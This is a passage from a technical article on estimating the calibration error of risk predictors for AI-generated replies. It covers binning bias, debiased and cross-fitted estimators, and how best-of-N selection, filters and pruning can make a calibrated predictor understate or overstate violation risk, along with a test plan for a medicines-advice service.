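To estimate the inflation for a whole table, one can simulate a perfectly calibrated predictor by drawing a new verdict for each output, with a probability equal to its predicted risk. One then computes the ECE with the same bins, repeats the process a few thousand times, and averages the results. For the table of 1,000 outputs, the formula gives an average of 1.3 points, so a perfectly calibrated predictor would show almost half of the measured 2.9. The rest is unlikely to be chance, since such a predictor would reach 2.9 less than 1% of the time if the outputs were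 independent.

Roelofs and colleagues ran this kind of simulation at a large scale. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence scores and accuracy of ten image classifiers, so that they knew the true calibration error, and drew artificial test sets from the curves. In one experiment they drew a million sets of 200 outputs from a perfectly calibrated model, and the ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large. For every estimator they tried, the upward bias grew as the true error shrank. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) finds the same pattern in simulations. It also shows that the estimate falls steadily as the sample grows, and falls more steeply for better calibrated models, so small samples are most misleading for those models.

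Chance errors also limit what a test can detect. Roelofs and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and simulated predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. They needed over 10,000 outputs to detect a calibration error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Detection is somewhat easier for rare violations, because the chance error is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the risk, and at a risk of 1% this is a fifth of its value at 50%.

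### How many bins

The ECE can thus be too low, because wide bins let opposite errors cancel, or too high, because narrow bins contain few outputs. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, conclude that the ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average. For B equal-width bins and n outputs, they prove that the average error from sampling is at most √(2B ln 2 / n). With ten bins and 1,000 outputs, this bound is 12 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated predictor would show an ECE of only 2.4 points if each bin held 100 outputs and had a risk near 10%. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every predictor.

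*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives the exact expected value of the squared gaps for a perfectly calibrated predictor whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K equal-width bins and many outputs in each, this value is about K/(6n), where n is the total number of outputs. For 15 bins and 1,000 outputs, it is 0.0025, equivalent to a root-mean-square gap of 5 percentage points. Doubling the number of bins doubles the expected squared error.

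Futami and Fujisawa balance the two kinds of error and find that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size. With eight times as many outputs, the best number of bins doubles and the remaining error halves. This fits an earlier observation by Posocco and Bonnefoy that their square-root rule added bins slightly too fast when they tested estimators on 540 simulated score distributions. The theory doesn't give the exact number of bins, because that depends on how sharply the true violation rate changes with the predicted risk. It also assumes that the rate changes smoothly, which may not hold near a pruning threshold.

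Using too many bins also weakens a statistical test of calibration. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) reports that once the bins are narrow enough to keep opposite errors from cancelling, quadrupling their number halves the test's signal-to-noise ratio.

Language models add a further complication because their stated confidences cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with between 5 and 50 bins. The model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and mostly gave a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin edge slightly could shift a large share of the answers into another bin. The ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. When a predictor uses only a few values, it would be simpler to give each value its own bin.

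Roelofs and colleagues propose using the data to choose the number of bins. Their sweep method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the violation rate never falls from one bin to the next riskier one. They reason that true violation rates should rise with predicted risk, so a fall probably means the bins have become too small. On the curves fitted to real classifiers, the mean absolute bias was 0.347 for this method and 0.504 for the debiased estimator described below. They also found that equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator.

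The choice of estimator also affected decisions. For each of the ten classifiers, the team picked the recalibration method, out of three, with the lowest measured calibration error. They picked the truly best method in 3 of the 10 cases when they used the standard ECE and in 7 when they used the sweep method, though ten cases are too few to put much weight on the exact difference. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep method for all its measurements on language models. The sweep method is less suitable when violations are rare, because two neighbouring bins with one or two violations each can easily be in the wrong order by chance, and the sweep then stops at a few wide bins.

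### Subtracting the noise

For squared gaps, the inflation has a simple form. The expected squared gap in a bin equals the square of the true gap plus the variance of the observed violation rate. The data provide an estimate of this variance, which one can subtract:

debiased squared error = Σ_b (n_b / n) [ (v_b − r_b)² − v_b(1 − v_b) / (n_b − 1) ]

In the table, the first part is 0.00160 and the correction is 0.00063. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.00097, so the root-mean-square gap falls from 4.0 to 3.1 points. The bins with 100 and 50 outputs hold only 15% of the outputs but account for about three quarters of the correction.

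Roelofs and colleagues found that this estimator was less biased than their sweep method when the model was perfectly calibrated, but more biased on the realistic curves. It is therefore the better choice for a tester who expects good calibration. Its result can be negative, in which case people usually report zero, and it does not correct for errors that cancel inside a bin.

No similar subtraction works exactly for absolute gaps. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest case, a predictor that gives every output a risk of 50%. If the true violation rate is θ, the expected value of any estimate from n verdicts is a polynomial in θ. The true calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, which cannot be a polynomial because it has a kink at 0.5.

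### Taking the direction from other outputs

An absolute gap is a signed gap multiplied by +1 or −1, whichever makes it positive. The binned ECE chooses this sign from the same outputs that it then averages, so chance deviations always count as error. The V-ECE estimator of Berta and colleagues chooses the sign from different outputs:

1. Split the test outputs at random into five parts.
2. Fit a calibration map on four of them.
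3. For each output in the remaining part, see whether the map puts the violation rate above or below the predicted risk r. If above, record V − r. If below, record r − V.
4. Do the same with each of the other parts left out, and average all the recorded values.

If the map has the right side, the recorded value averages |c(r) − r|, which is the true error at that risk. If it has the wrong side, the average is −|c(r) − r|. A bad map can therefore only lower the result, and the estimate is at most the true calibration error on average. For a perfectly calibrated predictor the average is zero whichever side the map picks. (Reporting negative results as zero weakens this guarantee slightly.)

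The map only needs to show whether the true violation rate is above or below the predicted risk. For example, outputs with a predicted risk of 10% and a true violation rate of 14% contribute 4 points on average whether the map gives 11% or 30%, because both are above 10%. The correct side is hard to determine only where the gap is small, and a mistake there has little effect on the estimate.

Berta and colleagues tested the method on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, made up of eight models on each of 22 datasets. Since nobody knows the true calibration error of a real classifier, they trained a separate model, TabICLv2, to predict the real outcomes from each classifier's scores. They then treated its predictions as the true rates and drew new outcomes from them three times. The median true error was 1.2 points. Their appendix gives these results for absolute gaps:

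| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true error | Share of tests with an estimate that was too high |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% |
| ECE, 15 equal-count bins | 1.21 | 75% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% |

V-ECE thus replaces an overestimate with a smaller underestimate. For squared gaps, its median ratio in the appendix was only about half, because the map must also get the size of the gaps right. The paper gives inconsistent results for how V-ECE compares with the debiased estimator on squared gaps. In the main text, V-ECE is significantly more accurate, but in the appendix the debiased estimator is slightly ahead and the difference is not significant. The debiased estimator is much simpler and remains a reasonable choice for squared gaps.

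The benchmark used classifiers for tabular data, so the ratios may differ for language models. It also showed that a biased estimator can still compare models well. In the appendix, ranking the eight models on a dataset by ordinary ECE with equal-width bins gave a rank correlation of 0.79 with their true order by absolute calibration error, compared with 0.66 for V-ECE. All eight models had the same number of test outputs, so the inflation was similar for each and mostly left the order intact. If two search settings leave different numbers of outputs, comparing their ordinary ECEs would favour the setting with more outputs.

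### Small gaps at low risk

All these estimators measure gaps in percentage points, which can be misleading when violations are rare. A predictor that assigns every output zero risk has a true calibration error equal to the violation rate. If 0.5% of outputs are violations, its error is 0.5 points, far lower than that of most guard models, even though it misses every violation. *TCE* (2023) points out more generally that a low calibration error may come from good calibration or from rare events, and that one can't tell which from the error alone.

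The loss of information matters most to a service that accepts outputs whose predicted risk is below a threshold. If it accepts 100,000 outputs at a predicted risk of 0.1%, the expected number of violations is 100, but a true rate of 1% would produce about 1,000. The same gap of 0.9 percentage points between 30% and 30.9% would hardly affect any decision. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 may matter much more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301, and suggests giving more weight to predictions near 0 and 1 when rare events matter most.

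*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reports simulations with a true average risk of 3%. TabICLv2, the model that Berta and colleagues used, underestimated this average by 0.62 to 0.67 percentage points when it had 3,000 rows of training data. That error is over a fifth of the true risk. The model's developers set a temperature of 0.9, which makes predictions more extreme and so pushes small risks down.

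A simple remedy is to divide the number of violations found by the number predicted. For the four bins of the table, the ratios are 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 and 0.9. The lowest-risk bin has the smallest gap in percentage points but the largest relative error, though the 95% interval for its ratio, 0.95 to 2.3, includes 1. A service can also compute the ratio for all outputs below an acceptance threshold to see how many violations it lets through relative to the number it expects.

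Relative errors are harder to estimate. For small risks, a perfect predictor's expected gap, as a share of the risk, is about √(2 / (πnp)), where np is the expected number of violations. With ten expected violations, the gap is 25% of the risk. With far fewer than one expected violation, it approaches twice the risk. For example, 100 outputs at a risk of 0.1% usually contain no violations, giving a gap of 0.1 percentage points, and occasionally contain one, giving a gap of 0.9 points. Measuring the ratio between predicted and actual risk to within about 20%, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 100 violations. This requires about 10,000 independent outputs at a violation rate of 1%, and about 100,000 at 0.1%.

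## Which pruning rules preserve calibration and which break it

A reply's text is complete before the system compares it with any others. In the medicines service, a reply with a safe dose is equally safe whether the system compares it with one other candidate or thirty-one. It seems to follow that a calibrated risk predictor should stay calibrated however many candidates the system generates and discards.

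Pruning can break calibration even though it doesn't alter any reply. A predicted risk describes a group of replies, and pruning removes some of them, so the rest may violate at a different rate. This can happen even with a deterministic checker, which always gives the same verdict on the same text.

### One condition for every rule

Take all the candidates to which a calibrated predictor gives risk r. Let k₁ be the share of the violations among them that a pruning rule keeps, and k₀ the share of the non-violations that it keeps. The violation rate among the survivors is

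r k₁ / (r k₁ + (1 − r) k₀).

For candidates with the same predicted risk r, where r is between 0 and 1, a pruning rule preserves calibration if and only if it keeps the same fraction of violations as of non-violations. If it keeps a fraction k₁ of violations and k₀ of non-violations, it multiplies the odds of a violation by k₁/k₀.

Predicted risks that are calibrated before pruning can be far too low afterward if the pruning rule favors violations. If a rule keeps a share k of the candidates with predicted risk r, the violation rate among those it keeps can be as high as r/k, capped at 100%. At a predicted risk of 6.5%, a rule that keeps one candidate in 32 could in principle keep only violations.

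### Rules that preserve calibration

*Random discarding* keeps each candidate with the same probability, whatever its text, prompt or score, so k₁ and k₀ both equal that probability. The true calibration error stays the same, even though the measured ECE rises.

A fixed cut-off preserves calibration if every survivor is counted. Suppose the system discards all candidates with a predicted risk above 10% and uses all the others. At any given risk, it keeps either every candidate or none, so k₁ = k₀ wherever there are survivors. The average violation rate and the average predicted risk fall together. This requires calibration at each risk, not just on average over a wide bin, because the cut-off may split the bin.

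*Rules that use other information.* A pruning rule may look at a reply's length, the topic of the prompt or the scores of rival candidates. Zhuang and colleagues give a general condition for such rules in their Proposition 4. Write T for all the information, besides the predicted risk, that determines whether the system keeps a candidate. Suppose the predictor is calibrated given both:

P(V = 1 | r, T = t) = r for every value t.

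Then pruning preserves calibration. To see why, sort the candidates with risk r into groups by their value of T. Every group has a violation rate of r. The rule treats all members of a group alike, so it keeps or discards whole groups, and any collection of groups that each violate at rate r also violates at rate r. In symbols, with K for the event that the system keeps the candidate,

P(V = 1 | r, K) = E[ P(V = 1 | r, T) | r, K ] = r.

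The first equality follows from the tower property, by which the average of a population equals the average of its subgroup averages, weighted by size. The property applies here because r and T together determine K, so K gives no further information about the verdict.

This condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which only requires the groups' rates to average r. Some groups may be far above r and others far below it, and a rule that favours the higher groups will break the calibration.

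A pruning rule can easily break calibration by accident. Random discarding and a fixed cut-off each preserve calibration. But applying a cut-off and then picking one survivor per prompt at random generally does not, because a candidate's chance of being picked depends on how many other candidates for its prompt survived.

### Easy and hard prompts

Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the predictor labels every candidate either "low risk" or "high risk". On easy prompts, 90% of candidates get the low-risk label, and 2% of those violate. On hard prompts, 30% get the low-risk label, and 20% of those violate. Candidates for the same prompt are independent, and the label doesn't show which kind of prompt a candidate came from.

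With one candidate per prompt, 100 easy prompts give 90 candidates labeled low-risk, with 1.8 violations on average, and 100 hard prompts give 30, with 6 violations on average. Together that is 7.8 violations in 120 candidates, so a calibrated predictor assigns a 6.5% risk to the low-risk label.

Now the system generates N candidates and returns one with the low-risk label whenever there is one, choosing at random if there are several. The chance that a prompt has no such candidate is 0.1^N if it is easy and 0.7^N if it is hard. The violation rate among the returned low-risk outputs is therefore

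[0.02 (1 − 0.1^N) + 0.20 (1 − 0.7^N)] / [(1 − 0.1^N) + (1 − 0.7^N)].

| N | Low-risk outputs returned per 100 easy prompts | Per 100 hard prompts | Violation rate, one returned per prompt | Violation rate, all low-risk candidates counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 99 | 51 | 8.1% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 100 | 76 | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 100 | 94 | 10.7% | 6.5% |
| 32 | 100 | 100 | 11.0% | 6.5% |

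Extra candidates make little difference on easy prompts, since 90% of them already had a low-risk candidate. On hard prompts, they raise the chance of finding one from 30% to near certainty. The share of returned low-risk outputs that come from easy prompts therefore falls from three quarters to half, and the violation rate among outputs labeled low-risk rises from 6.5% to 11%, even though the individual candidates are no riskier than before.

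If the system keeps and counts all the low-risk candidates, the mix doesn't change. With N = 8, the 200 prompts give 720 low-risk candidates from easy prompts and 240 from hard ones, still three to one. But a tester who keeps all 960, computes a violation rate for each prompt and then averages those rates gives every prompt equal weight and gets 10.7% again.

The service as a whole still becomes safer. Suppose high-risk candidates violate half the time on both kinds of prompt, and the system returns one only when every candidate is high-risk. Increasing the number of candidates from one to eight then cuts the overall violation rate from 23.9% to 11.9%. A team that monitored only the overall rate could miss that its low-risk label had become less reliable.

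A system that retries until it gets a low-risk candidate ends up at 11%, because every prompt eventually contributes one. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, illustrates the same difference with students. Their true ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their observed ability adds an error with the same standard deviation. A college admits everyone whose observed ability is above 0. For an admitted student observed at 1, the best prediction of true ability is 0.5, the same as for any student observed at 1, because admission only removes students below the cut-off. In Yekutieli's other case, every student contributes an observation above 0, as if the weaker ones could resit until they passed. The best prediction for an observation of 1 then drops to 0.10, because weak students are now as likely to be included as strong ones.

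### Why the violation rate at a fixed winning score cannot fall

The example has only two labels. Zhuang and colleagues prove a more general result for best-of-N with finely graded scores, their Proposition 1. In terms of risk, it says that the violation rate among returned outputs with a given predicted risk cannot fall as N rises, under two assumptions about how prompts differ in difficulty:

- Among candidates with the same predicted risk, those for harder prompts violate at least as often as those for easier ones.
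- For any risk r, a candidate for a harder prompt is at least as likely to have a predicted risk above r as a candidate for an easier one.

They also assume that candidates for the same prompt are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that no two have the same score.

For a prompt of difficulty d, m(d) is the violation rate among candidates with predicted risk r, and G(d) is the probability that a rival's predicted risk is above r. The proof has four steps.

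1. A candidate with risk r wins only if all N − 1 rivals have a higher risk. For a prompt of difficulty d, this has probability G(d)^(N−1).
2. Let w₁(d) be the share of prompts of difficulty d behind individual candidates with risk r. Among winners with risk r, the share w_N(d) is proportional to w₁(d) G(d)^(N−1).
3. The violation rate among those winners, b_N, is the average of m(d) with weights w_N(d).
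4. One more candidate multiplies each weight by G(d), after which the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The rate therefore changes by

b_{N+1} − b_N = Cov(m, G) / E[G],

where both the covariance and the mean use the weights w_N. By assumption, m and G never fall as difficulty rises. If one draws two prompts at random, the harder one has at least as high a value of each. The covariance of two quantities that move together in this way cannot be negative, so neither can the change.

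A calibrated predictor has b₁ = r at N = 1. For larger N, the violation rate at score r is therefore at least r, so the predictor either stays calibrated or understates the risk.

By the same formula, the rate stays the same if m is constant, which means that the score already accounts for everything about the prompt that affects the verdict. It also stays the same if G is constant, so that rivals' scores carry no information about difficulty. The rate can therefore change only if the score leaves out something that affects the verdict and the competition depends on what was left out.

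When scores are fine-grained, the shift can be much larger than in the two-label example. Suppose that three quarters of the individual candidates with a predicted risk of 6.5% come from easy prompts and a quarter from hard ones, with violation rates of 2% and 20% as before. A rival has a higher predicted risk half the time on easy prompts and 90% of the time on hard ones. The violation rate among winners with this score is 8.8% at N = 2 and 19.2% at N = 8. It rises because a candidate with this score seldom beats seven rivals on an easy prompt, so about 95% of the winners with this score at N = 8 come from hard prompts.

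To check the first assumption, Zhuang and colleagues used the average score of the competing candidates as a proxy for difficulty. They took answers to which their 9-billion-parameter verifier gave a risk between 10% and 20%, and split them into three levels of difficulty. The violation rates were 24.4% for the hardest prompts, 6.6% for the middle group and 1.7% for the easiest. The paper acknowledges that this is consistent with the assumption but doesn't establish it, since the competing candidates' scores are only a proxy. The result does show directly that those scores carry a lot of information that the answer's own score leaves out.

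The second assumption could fail on trick questions. If the generating model keeps making the same plausible mistake and the predictor fails to detect it every time, rivals score well on the prompts with the most violations. The covariance would then be negative, and winners with a given score would violate less often as N rises. Such prompts surely exist, but they would have to outweigh the other prompts at a given score to reverse the overall direction there.

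Best-of-N also undermines guarantees about acceptance thresholds set using individual outputs. These guarantees usually require exchangeability, meaning that the outputs used to set the threshold and those it later applies to could swap places without changing any probabilities. *Certified by Abstention* points out that applying selection only to the later outputs breaks exchangeability, and that applying the same selection to both sets restores it.

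### The optimizer's curse

The outputs a search selects can also be riskier than predicted, because selection favours those whose risk happened to be underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose 10% of a set of candidates violate, but a predictor can't tell which ones, and its estimates are normally distributed around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of three estimates is 7.5% on average, and the lowest of 32 is 3.8%. In both cases, the candidate with the lowest estimate still has a 10% chance of violating.

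This differs from the problem with easy and hard prompts because the predictor here was never calibrated. Its estimates are right on average, so its overall signed gap is zero, but candidates violate at a rate of 10% whether their estimate is 4% or 16%. A reliability diagram of individual candidates would show a flat line at 10%, so a tester could find the fault at N = 1. A calibration map would replace every estimate with 10%, which would remove the curse. The Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend works similarly, by pulling noisy estimates towards the value expected for options of that kind. In the easy-and-hard example, by contrast, the diagram at N = 1 is perfect, so a map fitted on individual candidates has nothing to correct.

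Correcting for noise may not be enough to keep a predictor calibrated under best-of-N, because the candidates share a prompt, so the rivals' scores can help predict the winner's verdict. If the candidates had nothing in common, the rivals' scores would not help, the condition of Proposition 4 would hold, and a calibrated predictor would stay calibrated.

*Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) gives an example of both effects. An experiment compares ten treatments, whose true effects vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Half of that variance comes from a component shared by all ten. Each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the best treatment has a measured effect of 3.25. Adjusting for the noise in that measurement lowers its expected true effect to 0.65, which removes the optimizer's curse. Adjusting for the other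 nine treatments' lower scores as well reduces it to 0.40, because those scores are evidence that the shared component is low. This second reduction corresponds to the shift towards hard prompts.

Their formula also gives the opposite sign when the errors are shared more strongly than the true effects. The winner is then better than its own score suggests, as with the trick questions. If both are shared to the same degree, the two influences cancel. If the prediction uses all ten measurements instead of only the winner's, selection makes no difference, because those measurements already determine the winner. This is the condition of Proposition 4 again, with the rivals' scores as T.

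Whether probabilities are calibrated at each score or only correct on average also matters for cut-offs. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities with noisy measurements and selected the 932 that stood out most. 95% intervals computed from each measurement alone contained the true value for 95.1% of all the quantities but only 65.4% of the selected ones. Intervals that also used the correct distribution of true values contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected quantities, without any adjustment for the selection.

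The curse is smaller when the options' true values differ more. In simulations that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after publication, expected disappointment fell as the true values moved further apart. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) constructs a confidence interval for a winner's true value that needs less correction when there are fewer close competitors, and almost none when the winner is far ahead. The curse is close to its worst when the options are thirty-two near-copies of one reply, with scores that differ mostly by noise.

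Selecting the highest-scoring answer can inflate a language model's confidence even without a separate predictor. A common method samples several answers to a question, returns the most frequent one and uses its frequency as the confidence. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, prove that this frequency is, on average, higher than the model's probability of giving that answer. The observed frequency of any fixed answer is unbiased, but the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages (an instance of Jensen's inequality). For example, if a model gives each of two answers with 50% probability, the more frequent answer makes up 62% of ten samples on average. Measuring the chosen answer's frequency on fresh samples removes this bias.

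More sampling reduces the bias here, whereas it increases the bias in best-of-N. The extra samples make each frequency more precise without adding answers that have a real chance of being selected. But even an exact frequency measures only agreement among samples, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Filters that leave survivors safer than predicted

Pruning can also make a predictor overstate risk. Suppose 1,000 outputs have a predicted risk of 10%, and 100 of them violate. A separate filter, perhaps a program that looks up doses in a database, removes half of the violations and 5% of the other outputs. This leaves 50 violations and 855 other outputs, so the actual violation rate is 5.5%, a little over half the predicted 10%.

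The filter multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. If it worked equally well at every level of risk, it would lower the violation rate in a 2% bin to 1.1% and in a 50% bin to 34%. The error is therefore largest in percentage points near the middle of the range and largest in relative terms for small risks. Overstating risk is less dangerous than understating it, but a service with an acceptance threshold of 6% would send all 905 survivors for checking even though their actual violation rate is below the threshold.

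Pruning can break calibration when the filter adds information about violations that the predictor lacks. A fixed cut-off on the predictor's own score adds none, so it preserves calibration. A filter that does add information can raise the violation rate among the remaining outputs. For example, if careful replies tend to be long, a length limit might remove a fifth of the compliant outputs and none of the violations. The violation rate in a 10% bin would then rise to 12.2%.

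The extra information may come from a second score. Suppose a system computes a quick predicted risk u for each output and then a slower, more careful one, q. It discards outputs with a high u and reports q for the rest. Proposition 2 of Zhuang and colleagues covers this case. Assume that among outputs with the same q, the violation rate never falls as u rises. Then, at any given q,

rate among outputs with low u ≤ rate among all outputs ≤ rate among outputs with high u.

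The two outer rates are averages of the same rising function of u, one over values below the threshold and the other over values above it. The middle rate is a weighted average of the two. For example, suppose half of the outputs with q = 10% have a low u and violate at a rate of 5%, while the other half violate at 15%. Then q is calibrated overall, but if pruning keeps only the low-u half, q overstates the survivors' risk by a factor of two.

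The paper applies this to a routing system that answers directly when the quick score indicates high confidence, and otherwise reasons at length and reports a new score. The outputs routed to longer reasoning have a high u, so under the assumption they violate at least as often as their new score implies. On tasks where a low-confidence first guess marks the problems that benefit most from reasoning, the violation rate can instead fall as u rises, which reverses the inequalities.

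If q is calibrated over all outputs, it is also calibrated on each side of the threshold only if knowing the side adds no information about the verdict beyond q. To check for such information, Zhuang and colleagues compute the AUROC of the quick score within narrow bins of the slow one. A value away from 0.5 shows that the quick score still ranks violations. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, this AUROC had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the difference in accuracy between routed and other outputs. A value of 0.5 doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a score can be informative without ranking violations consistently in one direction.

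Opposite effects can also cancel. In the easy-and-hard example with eight candidates, 10.7% of the returned low-risk outputs contain a violation. If the dose filter then checked them with the same success rates, it would reduce the rate to 6.0%, close to the predicted 6.5%, and a tester would conclude that the system was well calibrated. But with two candidates, the same filter would leave a rate of 4.4%.

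### Calibration across many subgroups

*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes the guarantees of ordinary calibration as only marginal, meaning that they hold on average over everything except the score. Calibrating a predictor within many subgroups brings it closer to the condition of Proposition 4. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call a predictor multicalibrated if it is calibrated, to within a small tolerance, on every set in a chosen collection of possibly overlapping sets. For the medicines service, the sets might include questions about children, questions about painkillers, replies of over 200 words, and every combination of these.

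They wanted predictions to be fair to groups of people, such as loan applicants whom a lender might lump together with a poorer community. Their algorithm learns a multicalibrated predictor from labelled examples by correcting it repeatedly. They also prove that any existing predictor can be made multicalibrated without becoming less accurate, as measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

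This preserves calibration under two kinds of pruning. If a rule keeps exactly the outputs in one of the sets, say those of over 200 words, the predictor is calibrated on them by definition. If a rule changes only the proportions of groups that don't overlap, a predictor calibrated within each group is calibrated on every mixture of them. In the easy-and-hard example, suppose the hard prompts are those that mention a child. A predictor calibrated on both groups would assign low-risk candidates 2% on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones, and these figures would remain correct at every N.

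The protection covers only the sets in the collection, and some sets can't be included. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was badly wrong for the two dry days, but nobody could have identified those days beforehand. Similarly, no useful predictor can be calibrated on the set of replies that the pharmacist will reject, where the violation rate is 100% by definition. By contrast, a program can determine which replies pass the dose filter, so whoever fits the predictor can include that set if the filter already exists. The predictor would then give the surviving replies in the example a 5.5% chance of a violation.

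Whether a reply wins among 32 candidates depends on the other 31, and a predictor can take those into account if it receives them as input. The verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* reads all N candidates together, and it was better calibrated on the answers it chose than verifiers that read one candidate at a time were on theirs. Proposition 4 would lead us to expect this, although each verifier was judged on a different set of winners. Such a predictor's guarantee covers only the kinds of candidate pool in the data used to fit it, so calibration on pools of 8 and 32 doesn't guarantee calibration on pools of 256.

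Guaranteeing calibration on small sets also takes many labelled examples. The guarantee of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues applies to sets that make up at least a share γ of the population. Their simplest bound on the number of labelled examples grows with 1/γ⁶, so halving the smallest set multiplies it by 64, though they later improve this bound. The winners of best-of-32 make up about 3% of all candidates, and winners with a predicted risk in a narrow band are rarer still.

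All these guarantees, including the proofs for random discarding and fixed cut-offs, assume that pruning only selects among finished texts. Raising the sampling temperature, or cutting off replies while the model is still writing them, changes the texts themselves. The violation rate at a given score can then change within every subgroup, even if the subgroups' proportions stay the same.

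## How to test whether calibration survives a change of search setting

The conditions for safe pruning depend on the information the predictor leaves out, which nobody can list in full for a real predictor. It is more practical to keep the predictor fixed, change the search setting, and compare violation rates among outputs with the same predicted risk.

### The plan

The tester first fits the calibration map at a baseline search setting, such as one candidate per prompt or the setting already in use, with prompts that won't appear in the test. The tester then uses the same predictor and map at every search setting being compared. Refitting the map for each setting would instead test whether recalibration can repair the predictions.

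Before seeing any verdicts, the tester also writes down the settings, the bin edges and the smallest change that would matter. For the medicines service, the arms might be these, with the lowest-risk remaining reply returned in each:

| Arm | Candidates per prompt | Pruning | Source of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 1 | none | shared pool |
| B | 8 | none | shared pool |
| C | 32 | none | shared pool |
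| D | 32 | discard replies that fail the dose filter | shared pool |
| E | 32 | discard replies at random, as many as D discards | shared pool |
| F | 32 | drop risky half-written replies and continue copies of the others | fresh runs |

Comparing five arms with the baseline in four bins requires 20 comparisons. If each independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. The plan should therefore name one main comparison, perhaps arm A against arm C in the bin just below the acceptance threshold.

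*Certified by Abstention* follows much of this plan in its tests of best-of-N. It fixed the target error rate before drawing the test problems, used problems that its predictors had never seen, and repeatedly doubled the number of candidates, from 1 up to 32. In each of 1,000 random splits, half of the problems were used to set an acceptance threshold and the other half to test it. One arm set the threshold using individual answers, and the other used answers chosen by the same best-of-N selection. Averaging over many splits makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it adds no data, and one of the two models had only 149 problems. The test also left out problems with fewer than 32 usable answers. If unusable answers are more common on hard problems, this makes the test set easier than the full set of problems.

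### Replaying settings from one pool

If pruning only selects among finished candidates, the tester can generate one large pool per prompt, label it once, and work out what each setting would have returned. Because the settings share the same prompts, candidates and labels, a difference between them can't come from chance variation in generation or inconsistent labeling. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built pools of 4,096 complete reasoning traces per problem and drew a new working set (for example, 512 traces) in each of 64 runs.

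For best-of-N, there is no need to draw working sets at random. Sort the M candidates in a prompt's pool from the lowest predicted risk to the highest. The candidate at rank j wins if a random subset of N contains it and N − 1 candidates with higher risks, which has probability

C(M − j, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 32 candidates in the pool and N = 8, the lowest-risk candidate wins 25% of the time and the next one 19%. *WebGPT* (2021) used this kind of average over subsets to predict how people would rate the best of n answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) adopted it because generating fresh answers for every n is wasteful.

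The tester uses these probabilities as weights when drawing a reliability diagram. The violation rate in each bin is the total weight of its violations divided by the total weight of its candidates. Labels are most useful for the candidates with the largest weights. At N = 8, the ten lowest-risk of the 32 candidates account for 97% of the winners, so it is enough to label a random sample of the other 22.

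The pool of responses sampled for each prompt should be larger than the largest N in the test. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt and evaluated selection for every N up to 16. At N = 16 the only possible subset is the whole pool, so each prompt contributes a single winner and there are no other subsets to average over.

Some of their results cover only prompts whose 16 responses include both successes and failures. This restriction is reasonable for comparing how well different scores rank responses, but it would invalidate a calibration test because it selects prompts by the verdicts on their responses. In the uneven medicines service, where only a tenth of the prompts can produce violations, it would remove every safe prompt and raise the violation rate from 2% to about 21%.

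The weights assume that a candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. The verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* reads all the candidates together, so the tester would have to draw subsets of the candidates and rescore each subset.

### When a setting needs fresh runs

Replaying a pruning rule on stored replies works if the surviving replies would have had the same text without pruning. This can be true even when a system prunes during generation. The online version of Fu and colleagues' method generates 16 complete warm-up traces for a prompt, derives a confidence threshold from them, and stops any later trace whose confidence falls below it. Stopping one trace doesn't change the others, and a filter with the same threshold would have excluded the stopped traces if they had finished. So a pool of complete traces with their step-by-step confidence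 is enough to replay the rule, provided that each replay draws new warm-up traces and recomputes the threshold.

Arm F discards some half-written replies and uses the freed capacity to continue several copies of the others, so many of its finished replies share an opening that survived pruning. A pool of independently written replies would not contain these in the right proportions, so the tester has to run arm F afresh on the same prompts. A change of sampling temperature also requires a new run on those prompts, because it alters the text.

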